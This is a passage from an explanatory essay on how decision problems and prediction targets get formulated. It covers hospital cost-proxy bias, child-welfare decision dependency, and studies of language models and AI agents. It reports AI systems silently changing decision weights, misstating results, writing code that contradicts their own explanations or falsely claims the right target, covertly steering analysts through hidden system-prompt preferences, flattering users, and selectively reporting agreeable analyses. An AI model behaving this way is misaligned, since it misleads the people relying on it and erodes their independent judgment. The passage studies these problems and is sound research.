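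The chatbots also changed the method without telling the user. When Bohanec and colleagues asked ChatGPT how it had ranked the cars, it described adding up numerical scores with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for its three main branches, though it had earlier agreed to use rules. In another session it gave 3.15 as the total of a displayed sum that comes to 3.2. These examples come from a few informal sessions in 2025, with no repeated prompts, and newer models may keep better track. But changing the weights without telling the user changes the formulation, because it alters how much each objective counts after the person thinks they have settled it.

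In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), people compare criteria two at a time and rate how much more important one is on a scale from 1 to 9. The method then calculates weights and tests whether the answers are consistent. If someone says pay is twice as important as prestige, and prestige is three times as important as family time, they should rate pay about six times as important as family time. Saying that family time matters more than pay would be inconsistent.

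According to *CritLens* (2026), only 57.3 percent of the comparison tables that models produced were consistent enough to use. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had pairs of law students apply AHP to legal questions, and also had to discard 12 of 20 sets of answers because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent. The tasks differed, so the two figures don't show whether models or people do better. Consistency also doesn't show that the weights reflect the decision-maker's preferences, because a model could be consistent about preferences that nobody holds.

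Han and colleagues also tested whether better criteria lead to better decisions. In one version of their method, GPT-4o mini received instructions for the whole process in a single prompt. In another, it listed criteria, weighted them and chose an answer in separate steps. Another language model judged which version's criteria came closest to those the students had used. For GPT-4o mini, the judge picked the step-by-step version for 40 of 75 questions and the single prompt for 13. Yet the single prompt agreed with the students' final answers 80 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the step-by-step version.

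The version whose criteria were more like people's made decisions that were less like theirs. One possible reason is that the model worked out its answer partly without the criteria it had written down. Another is that the judge favoured longer lists, which are more likely to include whatever the students mentioned. Legal questions of this kind also have accepted answers, unlike a choice between two jobs. The result suggests that a sensible list of criteria does not prove that a model used it to decide.

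*LAMDA*, short for "Large Language Model as Decision Analyst", uses language models to turn a written description of a problem into an influence diagram, instead of asking a model what matters. The diagram shows the decision, the uncertain events and the values at stake, with arrows for how they affect one another. The workflow checks the diagram for faults and has the model regenerate the parts that fail. The researchers report that, on a set of typical decisions under risk, this led to better choices than the same kind of model made alone or with chain-of-thought prompting.

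They also applied it to discussions among disease control experts about a hypothetical pandemic, and say that people still need to review and refine the diagrams. A diagram based on what the experts said should reflect the model's own preferences less than a list the model is asked to write. But if no expert mentions the effect of closing schools on working parents, the diagram will probably leave it out.

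## Choosing what to predict in health care and child welfare

A statistical model that ranks patients or families usually predicts a single number, whereas a person can weigh many objectives at once. The model's builders have to turn a goal such as "help the people who need it most" into something they have data on. The model then ranks people by that measure, and anything the measure leaves out has no effect on the ranking. In the best-documented case, American hospitals wanted to find their sickest patients and used software that predicted medical spending.

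### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. They had its inputs, its predictions, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get.

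The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the programme automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

At the 97th percentile of the software's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted total medical spending in the following year, and did so accurately. At the median score, that spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

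Both findings hold because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' own behaviour. The software did not use race as an input. It ranked Black patients too low because it correctly predicted that less money would be spent on their care.

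Hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most from a programme, but each patient's benefit is hard to estimate, so they assume that the sickest would benefit most. Sickness is also hard to sum up in a single number, so the software's developers used cost instead. The study tested only whether cost was a good stand-in for sickness. If a care manager cannot help some very sick patients, even a perfect measure of sickness would pick some of the wrong people.

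Cost was a defensible choice because it is well recorded, sicker people cost more on average, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost. The case against cost is that the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase some kinds of spending, such as primary care.

The earlier calculations on forgotten objectives help explain why this reasonable choice went wrong. Leaving out an objective does little harm if it is closely correlated with one that remains, and cost and illness are closely correlated across all patients. But that relationship differed for Black and White patients, so predicting cost instead of illness, though harmless on average, consistently ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients.

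### What changed with a new target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. They then looked at the patients each model ranked in the top 3 percent.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
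|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The researchers call the three models' performance "notably similar" and stress that the share of Black patients nearly doubles. "Notably similar" is a little generous, since the patients chosen by predicted illness had about 40 percent more chronic conditions than those chosen by predicted cost. But someone judging the models by overall accuracy could easily have defended any of them.

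*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a common check, which tests whether a proposed target also predicts related outcomes. Cost would probably have passed, because the 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted cost had more than three times their share of chronic conditions. The test would have exposed the problem only if someone had run it separately for Black and White patients.

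The study's best-known estimate is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualify automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a hospital can't know in advance. The increase from 14.1 to 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a new target could achieve, although it comes from a single hospital.

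A count of chronic conditions may also understate Black patients' illnesses. Patients usually have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year versus 4.94).

Doctors could have corrected the ranking, since they made most of the enrolment decisions and could see more of each patient's record. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but they may not have made up for any, because the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.83).

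The researchers took their analysis to the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

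They then planned an unpaid collaboration to put a better target into a future version of the product, so the 84 percent comes from a test on existing records, not a change in who got help. The researchers also released an artificial dataset modelled on the hospital's patients, which others have since used to test language models.

### How a data team settles on a target

Obermeyer and colleagues could examine the finished target but not the meetings that led to it. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how a target gets chosen at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017 and carried out more than 50 interviews. The paper gives the company and its staff invented names.

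One of its subsidiaries, "CarCorp", sells car dealers the details of people who want to finance a car but have poor credit. A project manager wanted to use data science to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. This goal went through several versions.

1. Staff disagreed about what made a good lead. Some thought it was salary, and others thought it was whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They settled on whether the person could get finance.
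2. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.
3. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so there was too little data for matching. Credit scores matter a great deal to dealers, and CarCorp had rough scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the team tried to predict the scores of the rest.
4. Different suppliers gave the scores in ranges that overlapped. Market research and trade wisdom suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the target became whether someone's score was above 500.

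Each step solved a practical problem, and nobody set out to change the goal. But the goal shifted from keeping dealers happy to determining whether a stranger's credit score was above or below 500.

Matching would have given nearly everyone looking for a loan some chance of reaching a dealer, but the model would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The cut-off might have introduced dealers to people unlike their usual customers, but CarCorp might never have passed on anyone scoring below 500, even though some dealers had perhaps lent to similar people. Passi and Barocas decline to say which is fairer, because it depends on whether one cares more about access to loans or about correcting dealers' biases. Neither target measures whether the borrower could afford the loan.

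The project failed anyway. The team could not separate people just below 500 from people just above it, and its best models did slightly better than a coin toss. Free tax data didn't help, and the team decided against buying commercial data because they couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it. Two months later the company halted the project.

Afterwards, a business analyst explained that it is hard to tell one kind of bad credit from another because people have "a thousand reasons" for it. That is a sensible account of why the final target was hard to predict, but in it the target has replaced the original goal of identifying good leads.

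This is one unfinished project, and Passi and Barocas chose it because the negotiation was especially visible, though they saw similar patterns in others. They also found that staff did not explicitly discuss the ethics of the targets, and that business requirements, cost and the available data had much more influence. The paper can't show how often targets drift in this way, but it explains how a team of reasonable people can end up with a target that none of them would have proposed at the start.

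Better testing may not reveal the problem either. Passi and Barocas give the example of models that use arrests as a stand-in for crime. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, the same distortion appears in both the training data and the test data, so the model looks accurate, much as the cost predictions did.

### Outcomes that past decisions have already changed

A target can also mislead when the data measure the right outcome but earlier decisions have affected that outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues had to check that the care programme had not improved patients' health much, because it might have helped some of the patients who looked healthy. This problem can be severe in child welfare.

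When someone reports a concern about a child to a hotline, staff decide whether to open an investigation, which can lead to services such as counselling and home visits. They want to know which children would be at high risk if nobody stepped in, but the records show only what happened after the agency's decisions, which for many families included help.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Jennifer Zhang and Amanda Coston of the University of California, Berkeley, call this problem decision dependency. Their notation makes it precise:

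- X is what the agency knows about a case at the time of the call, such as the child's age and the number of earlier referrals.
- T is 1 if the agency stepped in and 0 if it did not.
- Y is the recorded outcome, here whether the hotline receives another referral within six months.
- Y(0) is the outcome that would have followed if the agency had not stepped in.

A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among cases with the same X. But hotline staff need E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome those cases would have had without intervention.

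The two can rank families in opposite orders, as in this invented example.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 100 | 100 |
| Families that got services | 60 | 10 |
| New referrals among them | 6 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Families that got no services | 40 | 90 |
| New referrals among them | 16 (40%) | 27 (30%) |
| Recorded rate for the whole group | 22% | **28%** |
| Estimated rate without services | **40%** | 30% |

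A model trained on every record would rank group 2 first. Staff who followed it would turn away more families from group 1, the group at higher risk, because services had worked for families like them. Services lower a group's recorded rate by the share of families that got help multiplied by how much the help reduced their risk. That is 0.6 × 30, or 18 points, for group 1 and 0.1 × 20, or 2 points, for group 2. A group will look much safer than it is when many of its families got help and the help greatly reduced their risk.

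The 40 percent in the bottom row is an estimate, because nobody knows how the 60 families that received services would have fared without them. Basing the estimate on the other 40 families requires four assumptions.

- Consistency: a family's recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision the agency actually made.
- No interference: services for one family don't change what happens to another.
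- Conditional ignorability: among families with the same X, whether a family got services is unrelated to how it would have fared with or without them.
- Overlap: some families of every kind got no services, so there is someone to learn from.

With these assumptions,

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Conditional ignorability gives the first equality, because it makes the families without services representative of all families with the same X. Consistency gives the second, because a family without services has Y = Y(0). The final expression is the recorded rate among families without services, which the agency can calculate.

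Conditional ignorability is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose staff tended to offer services to families who sounded cooperative on the phone, which the records don't show, and only 20 percent of those families would have had a new referral without help. Group 1's true rate would then be (16 + 12) out of 100, or 28 percent, and group 2's would be (27 + 2) out of 100, or 29 percent, so group 2 would be slightly riskier after all. If staff instead picked up on signs of danger that the records leave out, group 1 would be even riskier than it appears in the table. We can't tell from the data which is true, so someone who knows how the hotline works has to judge.

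### Asking language models to build the predictor

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write their code, so a model may end up choosing the prediction target. Zhang and Coston tested whether models would account for decision dependency without being asked. They gave each model a task description, an explanation of the columns and ten sample rows, and asked for Python code to build a predictor.

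For child welfare, the tasks used artificial hotline records in which intervention lowered the average risk of a new referral from 30 to 10 percent, and the agency intervened in about half of cases. For health care, they used a modified version of the artificial dataset from Obermeyer and colleagues. The target was cost, and the decision was whether to enrol patients in the care programme. For employment, they used data from a well-known American job-training scheme, and the target was what people would earn without training.

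The study covered 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six tested in August 2026 and five newer ones in late September. Each request had seven versions, ranging from no guidance to a full specification of the analysis. Each model answered every version 30 times, for 9,240 responses in all. The table shows the percentage of responses whose code used an acceptable method for estimating outcomes without intervention. In each cell, the first figure is for the August models and the second for the September models.

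| What the request added | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 / 23 | 0 / 2 | 20 / 78 |
| How the decision may affect outcomes, and when staff would use the predictions | 51 / 100 | 57 / 99 | 51 / 99 |
| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 56 / 99 | 67 / 99 | 79 / 100 |
| The same, with a fuller definition of the target | 68 / 100 | 72 / 99 | 78 / 100 |
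| The target and conditional ignorability in mathematical notation | 93 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| An instruction to train only on people without the intervention | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Target, assumption and instruction together | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |

The models could nearly always write suitable code once someone told them what to estimate and how, but they often failed to recognise the problem on their own. The September models were much better at this in employment but still poor in child welfare and very poor in health care.

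Averages don't show how much the models differed. Without guidance, the September models gave 34 suitable child-welfare responses, of which 24 came from Claude Opus 5.5 and 7 from Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, produced none in 30 attempts. In employment it produced only 3, while the other four September models each produced between 26 and 30. General capability is a poor guide to whether a model will choose the right target.

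Zhang and Coston suspect that models did best on the employment data because researchers who study cause and effect have written about it for decades. They had renamed columns and altered numbers to make the public datasets harder to recognise, but 26 percent of the September models' health-care responses still mentioned a source study, compared with under 2 percent of their employment responses. Many of the models had probably read about the cost-prediction scandal, but this didn't lead them to notice a different fault in the same data.

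The poor health-care result may also matter less than it seems. Only about 0.9 percent of the records involved enrolment in the programme, so enrolment would have little effect on average recorded costs. If it changed a patient's cost by $5,000, the average would move by about $45. The error would be larger among the highest-risk patients, who are most likely to enrol. In the child-welfare data, where the agency intervened in half the cases, the recorded rate would understate the average risk by roughly ten percentage points.

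Arguably, not every unguided response that missed the target was wrong. The child-welfare request was for a model of new referrals to "inform future screening decisions". Code that predicts new referrals from all the records meets the literal request, and the stated purpose only implies that staff need to know the risk if no one intervenes. But a good statistical consultant would have asked about the purpose, which Kimball's busy statistician failed to do.

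Even the simplest form of guidance contained a strong hint. It stated that outcomes might differ depending on the screening decision because "screening may have protective effects", and that the finished model should not need the decision as an input. An analyst who can write that has already spotted most of the problem. The near-perfect results with this prompt show that the newer models can act on a clue given in ordinary language, but not that a general description of the agency's work would be enough.

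### Warnings in the text and the wrong target in the code

Many unguided responses from the September models described the problem and then ignored it in the code. This happened in 57 percent of child-welfare responses, 40 percent in health care and 14 percent in employment. One employment response fitted a model to everyone's earnings, whether or not they had received training, and included a note that its predictions reflected "the historical mix of enrollment and non-enrollment" and did not estimate earnings without training.

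Of the 167 responses with this mismatch, 109 explicitly warned that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. An analyst who read the warning could ask for a different model, an option the hospitals' doctors did not have when they were given a risk score. But the warning is in the chat, and only the code goes into use, so a hotline worker who sees a score of 22 next to a family's name will not see the warning. Analysts may not act on the warning either, since expert analysts in a randomized study mostly followed the preferences of their AI agents.

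Responses that falsely claim to predict the right target are more dangerous. Among the August models, 3.8 percent of unguided responses made misleading claims, and the rate rose to 8.1 percent with the three prompts that described the setting. The added description probably helped models describe the right target without a sound way to estimate it. One such response trained a model on all the cases and then claimed the model would rank cases by risk "if a case were not screened in." With the same prompts, the September models made misleading claims in only 2 of 1,350 responses.

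Telling models to train only on people without the intervention solved the coding problem, but most of the suitable responses didn't name any assumption that the method relies on. Only 2.4 percent of those from the August models and 21 percent of those from the September models named one. An analyst could therefore get correct code without learning that the method fails if hotline staff act on information missing from the records.

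A follow-up with the August models tested whether analysts could find the problem by asking. After each child-welfare response, the researchers asked the same model which children's records it had used and how confident it was that this avoided distortion from services. The model could also answer that its approach did not try to avoid the distortion. When asked for a percentage, models gave this answer for 306 of 410 unsuitable responses, but also for 104 of 830 suitable ones. Models often answered differently about the same code when offered categories such as "somewhat confident". In 331 of 1,260 cases, a model that had declined to give a percentage chose a level of confidence. Asking the model is a useful prompt to look again, but analysts still need to read the code.

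### How far to trust the scores

Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, scored each response against a written rubric, and the researchers did not run any of the code. The rubric accepted three main methods. The code could train only on people who did not receive the intervention. It could train on everyone, with the decision as an input, and then set that input to "no intervention" when predicting. Or it could train only on people who did not receive the intervention but give more weight to those from groups that usually received it. In the invented example, each of the 40 families without services in group 1 would count 2.5 times, so their 16 new referrals would become 40 in 100.

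One of the researchers scored samples by hand to check the judge. The two agreed on whether the code was suitable in 104 of 105 cases in the main sample for the newer models, so the figures in the table are probably sound. They agreed less often on whether a response had acknowledged the problem (95 of 105), which makes the 57, 40 and 14 percent figures less certain. The judge also rated every explanation in that sample as matching the code, missing three inaccuracies that the researcher found. The judge, Opus 4.8, was one of the August models, so it judged some of its own work. Zhang and Coston suggest trying other judges, and a second one from another company would have been a useful check.

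The paper also excludes 44 child-welfare responses from the rates because the model declined to build a predictor for individual children. All but one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which often offered aggregate statistics on referrals instead. These refusals raise the question of whether an agency should rank families this way at all, which the scoring had no category for. According to the paper, suitable code does not justify using such a system.

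### Writing the target down

Zhang and Coston advise analysts to state the target in plain words and in mathematical notation, starting with the quantity they want to know, such as a child's risk of harm if the agency does nothing. The prompt should identify the outcome, the past decision and the information available before it, and explain how the decision could affect the outcome. It should also say which records to train on and which assumptions justify that choice. The analyst should check the columns, records, weights and prediction method in the returned code instead of relying on the explanation that comes with it.

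The advice is sound, but nobody has tested whether it improves analysts' work. It also leaves the hard part of formulation to the analyst, since anyone who can write such a prompt already understands the problem. It may most help analysts who know about decision dependency but would have forgotten to mention it. Other analysts might benefit from a checklist that includes the question "Did earlier decisions change this outcome?", much as category names were meant to help people list their objectives.

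The study covers only one way of choosing the wrong target, and it used artificial or altered data with no real agency involved. In its health-care task, the target was what a patient would cost without the programme, which Zhang and Coston acknowledge is an imperfect measure of need. A response could therefore fix this fault, get full marks for its code and still rank patients by cost, the measure that had put sicker Black patients behind healthier White ones.

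## Analysts and scientists whose AI suggests the question

An analyst can catch a badly chosen prediction target only if they have their own view about what to measure. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert working with an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter, while the agent writes the code and does the calculations. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts who estimate cause and effect from data. Anthropic ran the trial and makes the agent the analysts used.

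### Four choices with two good answers

The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory programme for farms in a fictional cooperative had raised productivity, then recommend expanding or ending it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, they spent about an hour on this with Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.8.

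During the trial, the analysts faced four decisions, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options from the trial's diagram. Obozrevatel's Russian-language news report, *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Decision | First option | Second option | Chose what the agent favoured |
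|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The whole membership | 81% |

Of the four decisions, only the choice of comparison method is purely technical. Difference-in-differences compares the change in the enrolled farms with the change in the others, whereas levels adjustment compares the two groups' results directly after allowing for known differences between them. The other three decisions belong to formulation, because the outcome is the objective and the weighting and coverage determine whose gains count.

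An invented example shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose the cooperative has 90 small farms and 10 large ones, and the large ones grow 60 percent of the crop. The advice raises yields by 6 percent on the small farms and does nothing for the large ones. The average farm then gains 5.4 percent, but the cooperative's total output rises by only 2.4 percent. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The analysts' threshold for calling the programme worthwhile was 3 to 4 percent, so they would expand it based on the first figure and end it based on the second.

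For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The researchers put this preference in a hidden system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user types anything. The prompt instructed the agent to argue honestly for its side, not to distort the data, and to give way if the data clearly favoured the other side. Another coin flip set its preference on the final recommendation. Because the preferences were random, a link between the agent's preference and the analyst's choice cannot come from the agent having spotted the better option.

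### How many choices the coin settled

The analysts went with the agent's side on 86 percent of the four analytical decisions, against the 50 percent that chance would produce. The paper also gives the effect as 72 percentage points, and the two figures are versions of the same result. Let a be the share of analysts who chose the first option when the agent favoured it, and b the share who chose it when the agent favoured the second. Since the coin made each preference equally likely, the rate of following is

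(a + (1 − b)) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

With a − b at 0.72, the share of choices that matched the agent's suggestion comes to 0.86. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, 72 percent of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently. In the remaining 28 percent, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and half of those choices happened to match the suggestion. So 72 percent is a better estimate than 86 percent of how many choices the agent's suggestion determined.

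Among analysts who stated a preference before the agent gave its own, 60 percent switched when the agent argued for the opposite option, and 6 percent switched when it agreed with them. These figures rest on fewer cases than the headline result. KIberblick reports that the agent spoke first in 77 percent of decisions, which leaves about 46 of the 200 in which an analyst could have gone first.

The trial did not randomly assign anyone to work without an agent. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, 11 further analysts chose to work alone. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 with an agent. They were also less experienced on average, so the gap may have little to do with the agent. The trial therefore shows that the agent's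 preference changed the analysts' choices, but not what the same people would have chosen alone or whether their work would have been worse.

### What happened to the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it favoured the alternative. An Italian report, TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, gives a p-value for this effect of 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main model, which adjusts for some of the analysts' characteristics. Both come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason not to rely on the more favourable of two borderline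 results.

The agent's preferences on the earlier decisions still seemed to shape the analysts' final recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, those four randomly assigned preferences predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the last step the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so they had already made most of the decision when they chose what to measure and whose farms to count. The 82 percent is imprecise because there were so few participants, but the mechanism is the same as in the invented example, and it works even if the agent has no influence on the last step.

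KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the agent's position had been fixed in advance. This is understandable, because people expect an adviser to have opinions and have no reason to ask where they came from. The analysts' own accounts of their choices are more troubling. Afterwards they recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent of those surveyed rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments when asked to justify their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

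Analysts who don't mention the AI agent when explaining their choice of measure haven't necessarily forgotten its role. Someone explaining why they measured yield per hectare will normally give reasons for using hectares without saying who first suggested them. The omission still matters to readers, because the report gives them no sign that another analyst with another agent might have measured something else.

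Experts were already leaving such influences out of their explanations before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the professionals mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features and the neighbourhood.

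### Persuasion, indifference or saved effort

An analyst may follow an agent's preference for different reasons. The agent may have convinced the analyst that yield per hectare is the better measure. The analyst may think that either measure will do and accept the one offered. Or the analyst may suspect that the choice matters but not want to spend twenty minutes finding out. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

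TecnoAndroid's article defends the analysts on the first reading, arguing that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up intellectual autonomy. That seems right about any one analyst. But a coin flip determined which option the agent argued for, and it was equally successful either way, so hearing a good case for one option was poor evidence that it was the better one. The analysts mostly heard only one case. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and in 39 percent of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

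Indifference or a wish to save effort explains that 39 percent better than persuasion does. Persuasion is a better explanation for the switching, although people can also drop a mild preference without being convinced. The researchers think many analysts had no opinion before they heard from the agent, because they knew the methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. If so, these analysts formed their opinions from the first reasons they heard, as one would expect from research on constructed preferences.

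The readings come apart under conditions that this trial did not create:

- If the agent's arguments persuade people, hearing an equally good case for both options should bring the rate of following down towards half.
- If people are indifferent, they should start to care once they see that the choice reverses the recommendation.
- If people are saving effort, higher pay or the prospect of defending the choice in front of the cooperative should make them check more, and without it they should accept bad options about as readily as good ones.

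The trial can't test the last prediction because both options were always defensible. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro asked 3,132 people hard questions and always let them say that they didn't know. People who saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI said "I don't know" far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly, so saving effort probably isn't the whole explanation. However, these experiments used questions with correct answers, unlike the trial, which was designed to have none.

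Jana Lasser of the University of Graz, writing in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (2026), found the 86 percent unsurprising. She suspects that people are easier to influence when the task matters less to them and when the influence agrees with their own leanings, and she describes the farm task as low in stakes and fairly neutral in values. The stakes were low for the analysts, but the values are less neutral than they look, because weighting by production counts large farms more than small ones. An analyst working for small farmers would probably care a great deal about that choice.

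The trial also had no human adviser. KIberblick compares the agent's effect to anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later judgments towards it, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. A confident colleague who speaks first might influence people just as much, but one colleague can't advise every analyst at once.

### One preference for everyone, or many

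Random preferences are useful in an experiment but unusual in practice. Herdağdelen and colleagues strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect. An ordinary agent would probably push less hard, but it would still push toward some options. Without any instruction to take a side, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

In the trial, the coin spread the agents' influence evenly over both options, but in ordinary use the influence would add up. If every analyst's agent favoured the same options, and analysts followed at the rates in the table, independently for each decision, then about 55 percent of them would make all four choices identically (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81). If each choice were an even toss-up, the figure would be one in sixteen. A second analyst's agreement with the first would be much less reassuring if both had the same adviser. Lasser calls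 this risk a decision "monoculture". She also notes that a company could use this influence deliberately, by writing its preferences into the instructions of every agent its staff use.

Other research seems to show the opposite. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents analyse data without a person. Every run on a task had the same data, hypothesis and estimand (the exact quantity to estimate). On a task with American election-survey data, the estimates still ranged from negative to positive, even among analyses that passed a check of their methods. The runs differed in how many other variables they controlled for, which regression method they used, how they calculated uncertainty and whether they pooled several years. Two other tasks gave similar patterns.

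A p-value normally measures how easily chance in sampling could have produced a result. In these runs the sample never changed, so all the variation in the p-values came from the analysts' choices. A reader who sees only one of the analyses cannot tell how typical it is.

The 91 percent agreement and this wide spread are compatible. Bertran and colleagues varied the underlying model and the persona in its prompt, and both shifted the conclusions. They also let many small choices vary, whereas Anthropic's researchers counted agreement on five large ones. Agents may well agree on the large choices and differ on the rest. Settling the question is also not enough to settle the answer, since the results pointed in opposite directions even though Bertran and colleagues had fixed the estimand before any agent started.

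Giving AI agents prior beliefs can shift the spread of their results in a chosen direction. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents personas with opposing beliefs about questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. After exploring several analyses, they tended to report one that fitted their initial belief. Each analysis reported this way can be sound by itself, even though the selection is biased.

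It is less clear how far human researchers do the same. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* describes researchers who analysed the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state, and whose conclusions tended to follow their attitudes to immigration. Bertran and colleagues cite studies in which many human analysts' prior beliefs were not strongly associated with their results. Either way, an agent can run dozens of analyses in the time a person needs for one, which makes it easier to select among results and harder for anyone else to detect the selection.

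### Keeping a view of one's own

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own. KIberblick adds steps analysts can already take with current agents, such as noting their own leaning before writing the prompt and recording which alternatives they checked. Turner would write standing instructions that require the agent to name each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. He also wants to know how the alternatives would change the conclusions.

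That last suggestion is the most useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's self-knowledge. Four decisions with two options each make sixteen analyses, which an agent can run in minutes. If fifteen clear the threshold, the choice of measure hardly matters. If eight do, the analyst can tell the cooperative that the answer depends on whether it cares about the typical farm or the total harvest, and let the cooperative decide. But the sixteen analyses cover only the options somebody thought of, which is the problem the pruned fault trees showed.

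An analyst who notes their own view first and then shares it with the agent may get the same view back with better arguments. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes AI research assistants that adopt the user's interpretation and play down inconvenient evidence. It cites a 2026 study of two weeks of conversations with 38 people, in which models often agreed with users more when they had information about them. Condensed profiles of the user produced the largest increases in agreement in three of the five models, and one model showed no significant change. An analyst is therefore better off keeping the note where the agent can't see it, at least until the agent has answered.

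It also helps to be clear about which decisions an analyst has handed over. Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code finds that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That division may work in software. In the farm task, it would leave the choice of yield per hectare to the agent as a detail of how to run the analysis, although that choice determines what the analysis is about. The same research finds that people who know the subject succeed more often with the agent and recover more easily from misunderstandings. An agricultural economist might therefore have resisted more than the analysts in the trial did, but the trial had no such group.

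### Who formulated a research question

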